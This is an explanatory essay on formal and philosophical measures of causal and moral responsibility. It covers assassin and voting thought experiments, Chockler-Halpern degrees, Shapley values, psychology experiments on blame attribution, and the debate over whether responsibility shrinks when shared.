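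Suppose two snipers have V in their sights, and the second is certain to fire. Firing is then the second sniper's only feasible action. If the first sniper shoots, he contributes to V's death, so shooting has an avoidance potential of 0. If he holds his fire, V still dies but he plays no part in it, so holding fire has an avoidance potential of 1. The first sniper shot, so he is responsible, because he could have avoided contributing to V's death even though he could not have prevented it.

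The alternative must be one that we could reasonably demand. A driver who hands over his car at gunpoint contributes to the bank robbery that the thief uses it for. He could have refused, but he might have died, so Braham and van Hees don't hold him responsible. They leave the question of which alternatives are reasonable to a moral theory. Their formal account therefore relies on a judgement about what people owe each other, much as the quality-of-will view does.

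Beckers revised this account for AI systems, though most of his examples are still about assassins. He intended it both for judging the systems' decisions and for the systems to use when making them. He treats whatever a correctly running program does as under the system's control, so he can concentrate on causation and belief.

One example shows how a person can cause a harm by trying not to. A bomb has two switches. An assassin controls one and thinks there is a 0.6 chance that his colleague will turn on the other. Turning on either switch will set off the bomb, but the switches use different detonators, and one detonator works only if the colleague's switch is on and the assassin's is off. So if the colleague's switch is on, the assassin's leaving his own off counts as a cause of the explosion, and turning it on does not.

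| The assassin's choice | Chance of an explosion | Chance that his choice causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn his switch on | 1 | 0.4 |
| Leave it off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

He turns it on, his colleague does nothing, and the bomb explodes. If responsibility required a failure to minimise the chance of *causing* the harm, he would escape it, since he picked the option with the lower chance. But he made the explosion certain when it had been only fairly likely. Beckers concludes that the chance of the harm itself comes first, and the chance of causing it is a tie-breaker. On his definition, someone who did *a* is responsible for outcome *O* if *a* caused *O* and, by the person's own estimates, there was an alternative *a′* such that either:

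1. P(*O* given *a*) > P(*O* given *a′*), or
2. P(*O* given *a*) = P(*O* given *a′*), and P(*a* causes *O*) > P(*a′* causes *O*).

The assassin with the bomb is responsible under the first clause, and the soldiers in the firing squad under the second. Each soldier believes the prisoner will die whatever he does, so the chance of death is the same whether or not he shoots, and by not shooting he could have made himself less likely to be a cause of the death.

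However, the tie-breaker applies only to exact ties. Suppose a hired killer can either take a job or turn it down, and he knows that if he turns it down, the client will give it to a better shot. He puts the chance of the victim's death at 95% if he takes the job and 99% if he doesn't. He takes it for the money and kills the victim. Neither clause applies to him, because his only alternative would have made the death more likely. So on Beckers's definition he isn't responsible for the death, and the replacement excuse works after all, provided the replacement is slightly more competent.

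Beckers could accept this and add that the killer is still to blame for what he did, since Beckers says something similar about an assassin whose bullet arrives too late. But this killer's bullet arrived in time. He didn't take the job to improve the victim's chances, whereas the vet acted to spare the dog a worse death. The definition takes account of what he believed would happen but not of why he acted, and his reasons make his excuse much worse than the vet's.

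## Can each person's share of responsibility be measured?

Even a perfect definition of causation would only settle whether an act was a cause. Suppose eleven people vote in an election and all of them choose Mr B. On the NESS test, every vote is a cause of his victory. If he wins by six votes to five instead, each of the six votes for him is still a cause. But if Mr B turns out to be a terrible choice, a voter who supported him in the close election seems more responsible than one who did so in the unanimous election, because she could have prevented his victory by changing only her own vote. Chockler and Halpern proposed a way to measure this difference.

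### Counting changes

To find a voter's degree of responsibility, we ask how many other people's votes would have to change before the result depended on hers. If the smallest number that would do it is N, her degree of responsibility is

1/(N + 1)

When Mr B wins 11–0, no single vote makes a difference. But if five of the voters had chosen his opponent, Mr G, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote for Mr B would have been decisive. So N is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If he had won 1,001–0, it would be 1/501. When he wins 6–5, the result already depends on each vote for him, so N is 0 and each of his voters has a degree of 1. Anyone who voted for Mr G has a degree of 0, because their vote did not help to cause Mr B's victory.

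The same method gives these results for the three assassin cases:

- *One Assassin*: V's death depends on A's shot, so A's degree of responsibility is 1.
- *Two Assassins*: V's death would depend on A's shot only if B had not fired. That is one change, so A's degree is 1/2, and so is B's.
- *Two Assassins (Hardy Victim)*: V would have survived if either assassin had not fired, so each has a degree of 1.

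The measure reflects how close the death came to depending on A's shot, not how powerful the shot was. That is why A scores higher with the hardy victim than in *Two Assassins*, even though his bullet could not have killed the hardy victim by itself. Chockler and Halpern remark that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure.

In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) apply the measure to a real siege in London. A drunk barrister aimed a gun at the police, and three marksmen shot him. The post-mortem found three wounds, any of which could have killed him. Each marksman's degree of responsibility is 1/3, because the death would have depended on his shot only if the other two had not fired. The barrister's degree is 1, because the police would not have fired if he had not aimed at them. An inquest found that the marksmen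 had acted lawfully, but this does not affect their scores, which would be the same if they had shot him out of spite.

### What the person believed

The degree of responsibility depends on what actually happened, including facts the person could not have known. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility the person could expect before acting. To calculate it, we list the situations the person thought possible, multiply the degree of responsibility in each by that situation's probability, and add up the results.

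Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. But each marksman thought there was a one in ten chance that his degree of responsibility would be 1, so all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

In a more complicated example, Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and thinks that four situations are equally likely. Her degree of responsibility would be 0 if Billy has already broken the bottle, 1/2 if their rocks hit it together, 1 if hers hits it first, and 1 if Billy doesn't throw. Her degree of blame is therefore (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4, or 5/8.

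In all three assassin cases, A believes that he is alone and that one bullet will kill V. If he is sure of this, he expects his degree of responsibility to be 1. So his degree of blame is 1 in every case, even though his degree of responsibility is only 1/2 in *Two Assassins*. This fits the view of philosophers such as Demirtas that a second assassin whom A knows nothing about cannot affect how much blame A deserves.

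A person's degree of blame also depends on whether we use beliefs from before the act or from after the harm. Suppose Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold would cost Glenn $300, so the spraying costs him $30 on average. Then Glenn catches a cold. Of every 30 people in his position who catch one, 20 would have caught it anyway and 10 would not. So the chance that the spraying made the difference is 1/3, and on this evidence that is also Joe's degree of blame. Chockler and Halpern suggest that the damage is now $100. This may be a sensible way to decide what Joe owes Glenn, but it is less plausible that Joe became more blameworthy when Glenn caught the cold.

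The degree of blame can also be the same for two very different wrongdoers. Suppose that all ten marksmen know they have live bullets, any one of which would kill the prisoner. His death would have depended on a given marksman's shot only if the other nine had not fired, so each marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1/10. Since they all knew this, each also has a degree of blame of 1/10. Each marksman in the squad with one live rifle had the same degree of blame, yet a marksman who knows he is shooting the prisoner seems more to blame than one who has a 90% chance of firing a blank.

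### Alternatives and intentions

Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions, though they think both seem necessary for moral judgements. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner added definitions of both.

Their degree of blameworthiness compares what a person did with what the person could have done instead. For each alternative, we take the probability of the bad outcome given the act and subtract its probability given the alternative. If the result is negative, we count it as 0. We then reduce it if the alternative would have cost the person more:

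blameworthiness = (increase in probability) × (M − extra cost)/M

M is larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less the costs matter. The person's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value this formula gives for any alternative.

Suppose Bob could save Tom only by giving up his own life. He does nothing, and Tom dies. The increase in probability is 1, because Tom would certainly have lived if Bob had sacrificed himself. If we set the cost of dying at 90 and M at 100, Bob's degree of blameworthiness is 0.1. If he could have saved Tom by throwing him a rope, and the cost of doing so was 1, his degree of blameworthiness would be 0.99. These numbers are illustrative, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the weight given to costs is somewhat subjective.

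The measure applies to one outcome at a time. In another example, six people will die if a man does nothing. If he pulls a lever, five of them will still die, but the sixth will have a 0.2 chance of dying. If he doesn't pull the lever, and pulling it would have required no sacrifice from him, his degree of blameworthiness is 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for the other five.

Despite its name, this measure does not include fault. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. Most people think it is reasonable to divert it, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition makes anyone who does so fully blameworthy for the man's death.

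They distinguish this person from a murderer by intention. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had the act made no difference to it. Someone who diverts the trolley to save the five would still do it if the man on the side track were going to die anyway, so they do not intend his death.

This rough test fails in much the same way as the but-for test. Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. He wants them both dead, and either death would be reason enough to plant it. If the bomb made no difference to Rufus, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella, and vice versa. So the rough test implies that he intends neither death. In their full definition, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider the two deaths together. Louis would not plant the bomb if it made no difference to either of them, so he intends both deaths.

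They don't combine intention and blameworthiness into a single number, because it isn't clear how. Their measure of blameworthiness also has a problem with groups. Suppose that fish stocks will collapse if more than a couple of fishermen fail to limit their catch. Every fisherman expects the others to overfish, so he thinks his own restraint would make almost no difference. Each therefore has a very low degree of blameworthiness, possibly far below an equal share. In the firing squad where everyone has live bullets and is sure that the others will shoot, each marksman's degree is 0, because he believes the prisoner would die even if he didn't fire.

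Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the fishermen's low scores disconcerting. They suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent, which could have saved the fish stocks and so has a degree of blameworthiness close to 1. Chockler and Halpern's measure might then help divide the group's blameworthiness among individuals, though Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the details to further research.

### Voters, abstainers and garbage

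If the only voter in an election chooses Mr B, her degree of responsibility for his win is 1. If he instead wins 100–99, each of his hundred supporters also has a degree of 1. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that one of the hundred might protest that she wasn't the only one who voted for him. Whether or not this is a good defence, it doesn't change her score, because the result depended on her vote.

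The scores can also change when we describe the same case differently. Suppose we represent one voter in the 11–0 election individually and the other ten as a block. A single change to the block is now enough to make her vote decisive, so her degree of responsibility rises from 1/6 to 1/2.

We also have to decide which changes to allow. In Sartorio's election, the bad candidate won 30–20 while 50 people stayed at home. If only the people who stayed at home can change what they did, ten of them would have to vote for the good candidate before one more vote could elect him. Each non-voter's degree of responsibility for his failure to win is then 1/11. But if the bad candidate's supporters can switch sides, five switches would produce a tie, and each non-voter's degree is 1/6.

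The same problem arises when Suzy's rock hits the bottle just before Billy's would have. If we can hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1. If we think a perfectly aimed rock could not have missed, we have to imagine instead that Billy didn't throw, and her degree is 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern suggest giving some variables more weight than others. In their example, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can hold only 999 pounds, so it collapses. According to their paper, each person's degree of responsibility is 1/2, but intuitively the person who dumped 900 pounds should bear more.

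The figure of 1/2 seems to be a mistake. If either person had not dumped their garbage, the porch would have held, so N is 0 and each person's degree of responsibility should be 1. This is a case of joint causation, like the hardy victim. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy and Billy a degree of 1 each when it takes both their rocks to break a bottle.

Adding weights doesn't distinguish the two people's responsibility for this porch's collapse either. On the weighted version, a person's degree of responsibility is w/(w + c), where w is the weight of their act and c is the smallest total weight of the changes that would make the outcome depend on it. Since the collapse already depends on each load, c is 0 and both people have a degree of 1, however much each of them dumped. The weights would distinguish them if the porch were weaker and could bear only 99 pounds. Either load would then be enough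 to break it, and the degrees would be 900/1,000 and 100/1,000.

Chockler and Halpern say that suitable weights would also solve the problem with the block of ten voters. But to get back to 1/6, we would have to give the block a weight of 5, the number of its votes that need to change. The more obvious weight of 10, one for each voter, would give 1/11. So we would need to know the right answer before choosing the weight.

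### Shares that add up to one

Halpern also began work with Itzhak Gilboa on a definition that would distinguish a 1–0 vote from a 100–99 vote. They planned to use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing up what a group produces.

If Mr B's supporters vote one at a time in a random order, and he needs six of the eleven votes to win, whoever casts the sixth vote for him tips the result. A supporter's Shapley value is the proportion of all possible orders in which her vote tips the result. If Mr B wins 6–5, each of his six supporters is equally likely to vote sixth, so each has a value of 1/6. If he wins 11–0, each of his eleven supporters is equally likely to vote sixth, so each has a value of 1/11. The values always add up to 1 because exactly one vote tips the result in every order.

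The table compares the two measures, using the corrected figure for the garbage.

| Case | Degree of responsibility, each | Total | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One Assassin* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Two Assassins* | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| *Two Assassins (Hardy Victim)* | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Vote of 11–0 | 1/6 | 11/6 | 1/11 |
| Vote of 6–5 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |
| Vote of 100–99 | 1 | 100 | 1/100 |
| Garbage on the porch | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |

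The Shapley value does differ between the only voter in an election and one of a hundred, but it is 1/2 for each assassin whether or not V is hardy. In *Two Assassins*, whichever bullet comes first is enough to kill V, and if V is hardy, it takes the second. Either way, each assassin is decisive in half the possible orders. The two people with the garbage also get 1/2 each, since whoever dumps their load last breaks the porch. This matches the figure in Chockler and Halpern's paper, but it still doesn't reflect the difference between 900 pounds and 100.

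*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the method to agents whose actions have uncertain results. An agent is responsible for an outcome if some group of other agents guaranteed it with this agent but would not have done so without this agent. This condition resembles the NESS test. The Shapley value then determines how responsible each agent is. In one example, an agent with a 0.8 chance of being able to stop is more responsible than an agent with a 0.4 chance.

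Whether responsibility should add up to 1 is a moral question that the mathematics cannot settle. Chockler and Halpern's degrees are not shares in the usual sense, since several people can each have a degree of 1 for the same outcome. (Alex Kaiserman has nevertheless accused their measure of assuming that there is a fixed amount of responsibility to go round.)

Some measures whose shares do add up to 1 have strange results. In *A Theory of Causal Responsibility Attribution*, Engl (2022) criticises one by Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher. Their measure gives people responsibility in proportion to how much their acts raised the probability of the outcome above what someone expected beforehand. If everyone was certain that a person would do something harmful, the act did not raise the probability, so the person gets no responsibility, even if the harm would not have happened without them.

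### Do people judge this way?

In 2012, Robert McDonald and Olivia Ballou tied for a council seat in Kentucky, with 669 votes each. McDonald's wife Katie had not voted. She worked nights and woke up about ten minutes before the polls closed, and he told her he didn't think one vote would matter. Lagnado and Gerstenberg point out in *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility* that intuitions about her responsibility conflict. He would have won if she had voted, but nobody expected the election to be so close.

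Lagnado and Gerstenberg explain the conflict by distinguishing two factors. Pivotality is how close a person's act came to making a difference, given what everyone else actually did. They measure it with Chockler and Halpern's formula, so Katie's is 1. Criticality is how much a good outcome seemed to depend on the person beforehand, and hers was low. One way to define the criticality of a member of a team is

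1 − P(the team wins if the member fails)/P(the team wins if the member succeeds)

In a team of two that needs both members to succeed, each has a criticality of 1. If one success is enough, and each member has an even chance of succeeding, each has a criticality of 1/2.

Lagnado and colleagues tested the two factors in an experiment with 40 people recruited online. Participants read about a game show in which contestants had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times. Some teams won if any member succeeded, some won only if everyone did, and others had mixed rules. Participants first rated how critical player A was in various teams. They then saw nine sets of four results and rated how responsible A was for each result, on a scale from 0 to 100.

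In one set of cases, a team needed A, B and at least one of C and D to succeed, and it lost every time. When everyone failed, two other players would have had to succeed before the loss depended on A, and his average rating was 48. When only B succeeded, one more player would have had to succeed, and A's average rating was 58. In the two cases where A could have won the game by succeeding, his average ratings were 82 and 90. So ratings rose with pivotality when criticality stayed the same.

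Ratings also rose with criticality when pivotality stayed the same. In two cases where A's pivotality was 1/3, his average rating was 31 when the team could have won without him and 54 when it could not. In two cases where his pivotality was 1/2, the ratings were 25 and 66.

Criticality can even outweigh pivotality. Suppose all four players in a team fail, including player A. If one success would have been enough, A could have won the game by himself, so his degree of responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's formula is 1. If the team needed all four to succeed, the other three would also have had to do better, so his degree is 1/4. But participants held A more responsible when the team needed everyone to succeed.

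Across all 36 cases, the formula's scores correlated at 0.77 with the average ratings. Combining them with criticality raised this to 0.90. However, a version that replaced the formula with the but-for test, scoring A as 1 if the result depended on him and 0 otherwise, reached 0.89. The formula and the but-for test made similar predictions in most cases, so the experiment is much better evidence for criticality than for 1/(N + 1).

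An earlier experiment by the same three researchers gives better evidence that people do not divide blame equally among everyone who failed. For a team to succeed, C, D and at least one of A and B had to succeed. Only C succeeded in one case, and only B in another. Participants blamed A more when C had succeeded, although three people failed in both cases. Chockler and Halpern's formula predicts this, because it gives A a degree of responsibility of 1/2 when C succeeded and 1/4 when B did.

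But that 1/4 is hard to justify. The team needed only one of A and B to succeed, and B did, so A's failure played no part in the loss. A gets 1/4 only because the original Halpern-Pearl definition lets us imagine that B failed. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, A's failure would not be part of any cause of the loss.

When all four players failed, participants blamed C and D more than A and B, although the formula gives all four 1/3. The Shapley value fits these judgments better. If we imagine the players failing one at a time in a random order, C's failure loses the game in 5/12 of the orders, and A's in only 1/12.

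Engl's measure also combines a score from before the event with one from after it, but his earlier score is the person's expected degree of responsibility, much like Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame. The measure can therefore assign some responsibility to a drunk driver who happens not to hit anyone. In a laboratory experiment, Engl showed participants two versions of each of four scenarios. In every scenario, they assigned more responsibility in one version than in the other, as his theory predicted.

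He also looked at what people do when they share responsibility. In an experiment by Armin Falk and colleagues, each member of a group of eight could choose to earn more money, but the group caused a harm if even one of them did. People were more likely to take the money if they expected more of the others to take it. We would expect this if they cared about their own degree of responsibility, though they may also have thought their choice would make no difference to the harm.

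### Replaceable shipbuilders

Two people can be equally necessary to what a group did, even if one would have been much easier to replace. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) tested whether being easier to replace affects how responsible people judge someone to be. Participants read about a village where building a ship takes a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor. One of each helped, and the ship was a success. The village also had up to three other people in each trade who might have helped instead.

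Wu and Gerstenberg measure replaceability as the probability that at least one of these other people would have been available. If each has a probability p of being available and there are n of them, it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1/2, a tailor with one possible replacement has a replaceability of 1/2, and a tailor with three has a replaceability of 7/8. Each additional replacement raises replaceability by less than the one before.

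The ratings followed this pattern. Fifty participants judged the shipbuilders, and another fifty judged gears in a machine with spare parts. The model's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for people and 0.96 for gears. These figures are less impressive than they look, because Wu and Gerstenberg chose the value of p that best fitted the ratings, and the number of replacements ranged only from zero to three. In *Corrigendum to 'If not me, then who?'*, they withdrew their statement that they had randomly assigned participants to judge people or gears. This weakens comparisons between the two groups but not the results within each.

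The effect was fairly small. The fitted model predicts a rating of about 88 out of 100 for a shipbuilder whom nobody could have replaced, and about 60 for one whom somebody would certainly have replaced. For about a third of the participants who judged people, a model in which replacements made no difference fit better. One participant explained that the ship needed all three trades, so the trades shared the responsibility equally however many people were available.

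The first experiment could not show that participants were thinking about replacements. Chockler and Halpern's formula predicts a similar curve, because each added replacement is another person who would have to be unavailable before the ship depended on the person who helped. Participants might also have given lower ratings just because a trade had more people in it. In a second experiment, Wu and Gerstenberg therefore varied how busy the possible replacements were, and found that ratings also depended on how likely it was that someone could have stepped in.

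All of these ships were successes, so participants were giving credit rather than blame. The results might be different for wrongdoers. Wu and Gerstenberg mention an experiment by Falk and Nora Szech in which more people were willing to let a mouse be killed for money when they were trading in a market than when they decided alone. A trader can think that someone else will make the deal anyway. The experiment shows that people may excuse themselves this way, but not that others accept the excuse.

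### Three votes or five

*Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026) reports three experiments, each with 50 participants, that allow a more direct test of Chockler and Halpern's formula. In the first, five club members voted on proposals, and participants rated from 0 to 10 how responsible each member of the majority was for the result. If the members vote independently, the formula gives each member of the majority a degree of responsibility of 1 for a 3–2 vote, 1/2 for a 4–1 vote and 1/3 for a 5–0 vote.

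The ratings hardly changed, falling by an average of 0.07 points for each additional vote in the majority. In the third experiment, which also included votes that failed, the estimated fall was again 0.07, but Hu and colleagues could not rule out that there was no effect. The second experiment used a toy that needed at least three of its five gears to spin, and ratings fell by 0.37 for each additional gear, which is still far smaller than a drop from 1 to 1/2.

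One possible reason people were so much more sensitive to pivotality in the game-show experiment is that they saw four results side by side, which may have drawn their attention to the differences. Another is that Hu and colleagues were mainly interested in influence, so their participants may have concentrated on that instead of the size of the majority.

Voters received higher responsibility ratings when they could influence other people's votes. In the third experiment, some voters were mentors who had advised other members how to vote. Mentors received an average rating of 8.3, compared with 7.3 for independent voters and 7.1 for the members they had advised. Mentors' ratings were higher when more of these members followed their advice. In the first experiment, members could see someone else's vote but received no advice. The observed voter was also rated more responsible than an independent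 voter, especially if the observed voter knew that others were watching.

Chockler and Halpern's approach can accommodate this if the model includes the effect of one vote on another. Suppose a proposal passes 5–0, and two of the voters would have copied a third, their mentor, however she voted. If she had voted against it, it would have lost 2–3, so her degree of responsibility is 1. But such influence does not explain why an independent voter's rating stays almost the same whether a proposal passes by one vote or by five.

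## Does blame shrink when more people contribute?

The fixed-amount assumption is that each outcome carries a set amount of responsibility, which the people involved divide between them. Its critics call it the pie fallacy, because a bigger slice for one person would leave less for the others. If every club decision carried the same amount of responsibility, each member of the majority would have a third of it after a 3–2 vote but only a fifth after a 5–0 vote. Hu and colleagues' participants did not judge voters this way, but people often do in other settings.

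People who talk of "apportioning" responsibility, or "shifting" it onto someone else, seem to assume that each person's blame shrinks when more people contribute. So does a wrongdoer who pleads that he was only one of many. When a government calls its enemy fully responsible for a war, it usually wants listeners to infer that the government itself has no responsibility.

### Guilt on a pie chart

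A common exercise in cognitive therapy relies on this assumption. In *Using a Responsibility Pie for Guilt or Shame*, Greenberger and Padesky (2016) ask readers to list the people and circumstances that could have contributed to an event they feel guilty or ashamed about, putting themselves at the bottom. Readers then divide a circle into slices, with bigger slices for whatever they think has greater responsibility, and rate their own portion last.

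Psychology Tools' *Responsibility Pie Chart*, a guide for therapists, explains that this order keeps people from assigning themselves too much responsibility too early. It also describes work with military veterans by Scurfield and Platoni, who propose telling clients that the responsibility for a traumatic event totals 100%. The aim is to reach a more realistic view, not to absolve anyone.

The exercise can show a guilty person facts they have overlooked, such as what other people did or how little anyone knew at the time. But the arithmetic can mislead. Suppose a woman lends her car to a friend who she knows is drunk, and he injures a cyclist. She gives 60% to the friend, 20% to the barman who kept serving him and 10% to the dark road, which leaves 10% for her. Then she remembers that another friend urged him to drive. If she gives that friend 5% and changes nothing else, her slice falls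 to 5%, although she has learned nothing new about what she did or knew. The road's slice is odd too, because a dark road can help to cause an accident but can't be morally responsible for it.

Without instructions, people don't always treat responsibility as a fixed total. *Responsibility judgments of wins and losses in the 2013 chess championship* reports earlier findings that people's ratings for two actors tend to add up to 100%. With more than two actors, they no longer do unless researchers tell participants to distribute a limited number of "responsibility points". Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, also found that blaming one of two agents more led people to blame the other less, whether the agents were humans or machines.

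### When each bullet is enough

In 1985, Zimmerman criticised the assumption that people who contribute to an outcome divide a fixed amount of responsibility for it. He agreed that several people can be responsible for the same outcome, but denied that any of them is less responsible just because the others are responsible too.

*Two Assassins* is the clearest example. A makes the same choice as in *One Assassin*, with the same beliefs, and his bullet is again enough to kill V. B's bullet doesn't change this. So if A is fully responsible for the death when he shoots alone, he is fully responsible when B shoots as well, and so is B. Kaiserman accepts this argument and says that each assassin has, in effect, his own pie. If the argument is right, the assumption that responsibility is a fixed quantity is false, because A would then have less of it once B had some.

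Kaiserman defends a general principle he calls individualism, which holds that how responsible a person is for an outcome depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the relations between them. Other people can still affect those facts. Suppose B slips A a drug that makes him uncontrollably violent, and A injures V. A isn't responsible for the injury because he had no control over what he did. B caused that loss of control, but A would be just as innocent if he had swallowed the drug by accident.

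Not everyone shares the intuition about *Two Assassins*. In a note, Bernstein imagines 100 assassins who each press a button that will launch a fatal missile strike on V. Many people feel that the large number of assassins makes each one less responsible.

We can test this feeling by replacing 99 of the assassins with faulty machines that press the buttons by themselves. V's death depends on the remaining assassin no more than it did before. Anyone who now thinks the remaining assassin is fully responsible was reacting to the other culprits, which is the mistake Zimmerman describes. Anyone who still thinks he is less responsible must believe that responsibility depends on whether V would have died anyway. That belief doesn't require a fixed amount of responsibility, but it gives the assassin a version of the replacement excuse.

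### When it takes both bullets

Zimmerman and Kaiserman disagree about *Two Assassins (Hardy Victim)*. A's freedom and foresight are the same in all three assassin cases, so Kaiserman looks at how much A's shot contributed to the death. With the hardy victim, A's shot no longer causes the death by itself, but only together with B's. Kaiserman concludes that V died only partly because of A, so A is less responsible for the death.

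To distinguish this from the pie, where B would take part of A's slice, Kaiserman replaces B with a gun that goes off by itself on a shelf. A's bullet is still only part of the cause, so A is still only partly responsible, but now nobody is responsible for the rest. The same is true if B fires but reasonably believes that his gun holds blanks.

Zimmerman thinks A is just as responsible as if he had killed V alone. A shot kills only if other conditions are also met. A's bullet would not have killed V if there had been a wall in the way, if V had worn a bulletproof vest or if the laws of physics had been different. In the hardy victim case, one of the conditions is another person's act, and Zimmerman sees no reason why that should matter.

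Kaiserman replies that the missing wall is only a background condition, while B's shot is a cause. But it can be hard to tell background conditions from causes. Suppose A shoots V in the leg on a remote farm, and V dies because the nearest hospital is three hours away. If we treat the distance as a background condition, A's shot was enough to kill V and A is fully responsible. If we count the distance as another cause, A is only partly responsible. Since Kaiserman lets moral expectations affect which facts we treat as background conditions, the degrees of responsibility he assigns depend on those expectations too.

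The table shows how responsible A is for V's death on four views, where 1 is full responsibility.

| View | *One Assassin* | *Two Assassins* | *Two Assassins (Hardy Victim)* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount, divided equally | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chockler and Halpern | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Kaiserman | 1 | 1 | Less than 1 |
| Zimmerman | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These figures don't determine how much blame A deserves. He believed that his bullet would be enough to kill V, and he had no control over how hardy V was. Kaiserman therefore allows that A may be as blameworthy when V is hardy as he is in *One Assassin*, even though he is less responsible for the death.

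### Is the formula a pie in disguise?

Kaiserman accuses Chockler and Halpern of committing the pie fallacy with their formula, 1/(N + 1). Chockler and Halpern say that a voter scores lower in a bigger majority because responsibility is more diffuse, and they admit that it might also seem more diffuse after a 100–99 vote than after a 1–0 vote. Kaiserman suspects that these intuitions really come from the thought that if other people are responsible too, there must be less responsibility left for each voter.

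The accusation fits Chockler and Halpern's remarks better than it fits their formula. The degrees of responsibility it assigns don't have to add up to a fixed total. If we replace B with a gun that goes off by itself, A's degree in *Two Assassins* is still 1/2, so B's responsibility can't be what lowers it. A's degree is lower because V's death is further from depending on A's shot, which is a fact about A's act and the outcome. The formula is therefore compatible with individualism, even if it gives the wrong answer. The Shapley value is more vulnerable to the accusation because it always divides a total of 1.

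### Groups and their members

Some philosophers think a group can be responsible for a harm and its responsibility is then distributed among its members. Kaiserman tests this idea with a man who kills V to further the aims of a terrorist organisation. In one version the man is a member. In the other, the organisation has recently revoked his membership but he doesn't know. Nobody in the organisation encouraged him to kill V in either version.

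Suppose a man murders someone. Perhaps an organisation is responsible for the death only if he is a member, because only then does his act count as the organisation's. But it would be strange if membership affected his own responsibility, since he does the same thing for the same reasons either way. Yet if members bore only a share of the group's responsibility instead of their own, joining a large organisation could make him less responsible for the murder.

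The appeal of distributing a group's responsibility is clearer when no individual seems responsible. Philip Pettit's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left port with its bow doors open and capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. An inquiry found many failings in the company's procedures, but the manslaughter case against senior employees collapsed because the prosecution could not prove they knew that ferries had sailed with their doors open before. This was partly because communication within the company was so poor.

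Kaiserman suggests tracing responsibility to earlier conduct, as we do with drunk drivers. People who neglected to set up proper procedures may be responsible for a disaster they could not foresee or prevent on the day, if they could have foreseen that bad procedures would lead to such a disaster. This doesn't guarantee that any individual is responsible. But if none is, Kaiserman sees no need to invent some responsibility for the members.

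### In favour of shares

Even if there is no fixed amount of responsibility to divide, people might be less responsible for a harm when others contribute more to it. Suppose five builders lift a heavy plank, and the strongest takes most of the weight. He seems to contribute more than the weakest. Bernstein finds it plausible that, other things being equal, a person's moral responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to their actual causal contribution, a principle she calls Proportionality.

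*Brute Luck and Responsibility* develops a similar idea using probabilities. Someone who punctures a tyre in excellent condition is more responsible for the flat than someone who punctures a worn-out tyre, because the puncture raised the chance of a flat more. This is plausible for tyres, but not for *Two Assassins*. If B is certain to fire and never misses, A's shot doesn't raise the chance of V's death, so on this account A isn't responsible for it.

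In *Graded Causation and Moral Responsibility*, Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs defend Proportionality with a measure that avoids this result. They measure how close an act came to being *sufficient* for the outcome, rather than how close it came to being *necessary*. Each bullet in *Two Assassins* was sufficient to kill V, but none of the bullets that hit the hardy victim was sufficient on its own to kill him. Their measure also seems to distinguish the two people whose garbage broke the porch, since 900 pounds comes much closer than 100 pounds to being enough to break it.

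Kaiserman's own measure is of this kind. He thinks that when several causes are together sufficient for an effect, one may do more than the others to make the set sufficient, but that doesn't make it more of a cause. In the same way, one co-author can contribute more to a book than another without being more of an author.

Ordinary people's judgements about punishment also seem to follow causal contribution. In *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*, Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022) gave 1,002 people stories in which a character acted either alone or in a group. In one story, Stacey realises that a climbing harness is faulty, straps Kate into it and asks her to climb first. Kate falls and dies. In the group version, Anita and James do this with Stacey.

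In experiments by Keshmirian and colleagues, participants assigned less punishment to a character who had acted in a group than to one who had acted alone, whether the death was intentional or accidental. They did not do so for failed attempts at murder. They were therefore unlikely to be excusing people for getting carried away by their friends, since that excuse would also apply to failed attempts. In a further experiment, the reduction was much smaller for acts that were disgusting but had no victim, such as eating a dead person's flesh. The researchers conclude that people punish group members less because they think each member caused less of the harm.

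The experiments don't show that people are right to think blame shrinks when more people contribute. Zimmerman could say that the participants were committing the pie fallacy. Kaiserman would ask whether Stacey's part was enough by itself to kill Kate, since his two cases with two assassins differ on that point.

### More of a cause?

Proportionality requires a way to compare contributions. Sufficiency is one measure, but necessity seems just as reasonable and gives the opposite result for the assassins. If one of the two assassins sent to kill the hardy victim decides not to shoot, the victim lives, whereas in *Two Assassins* the victim would still die. So in one sense, each assassin contributes more to the death of the hardy victim.

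Bernstein does not take sides. She thinks two ideas of causation are involved, one about producing an effect and the other about the effect depending on its cause, and that no clear rule determines which to use in moral judgements. She points out that both results involve moral luck, since the assassins can't control whether it takes one bullet or two to kill V, yet this changes how responsible each of them is.

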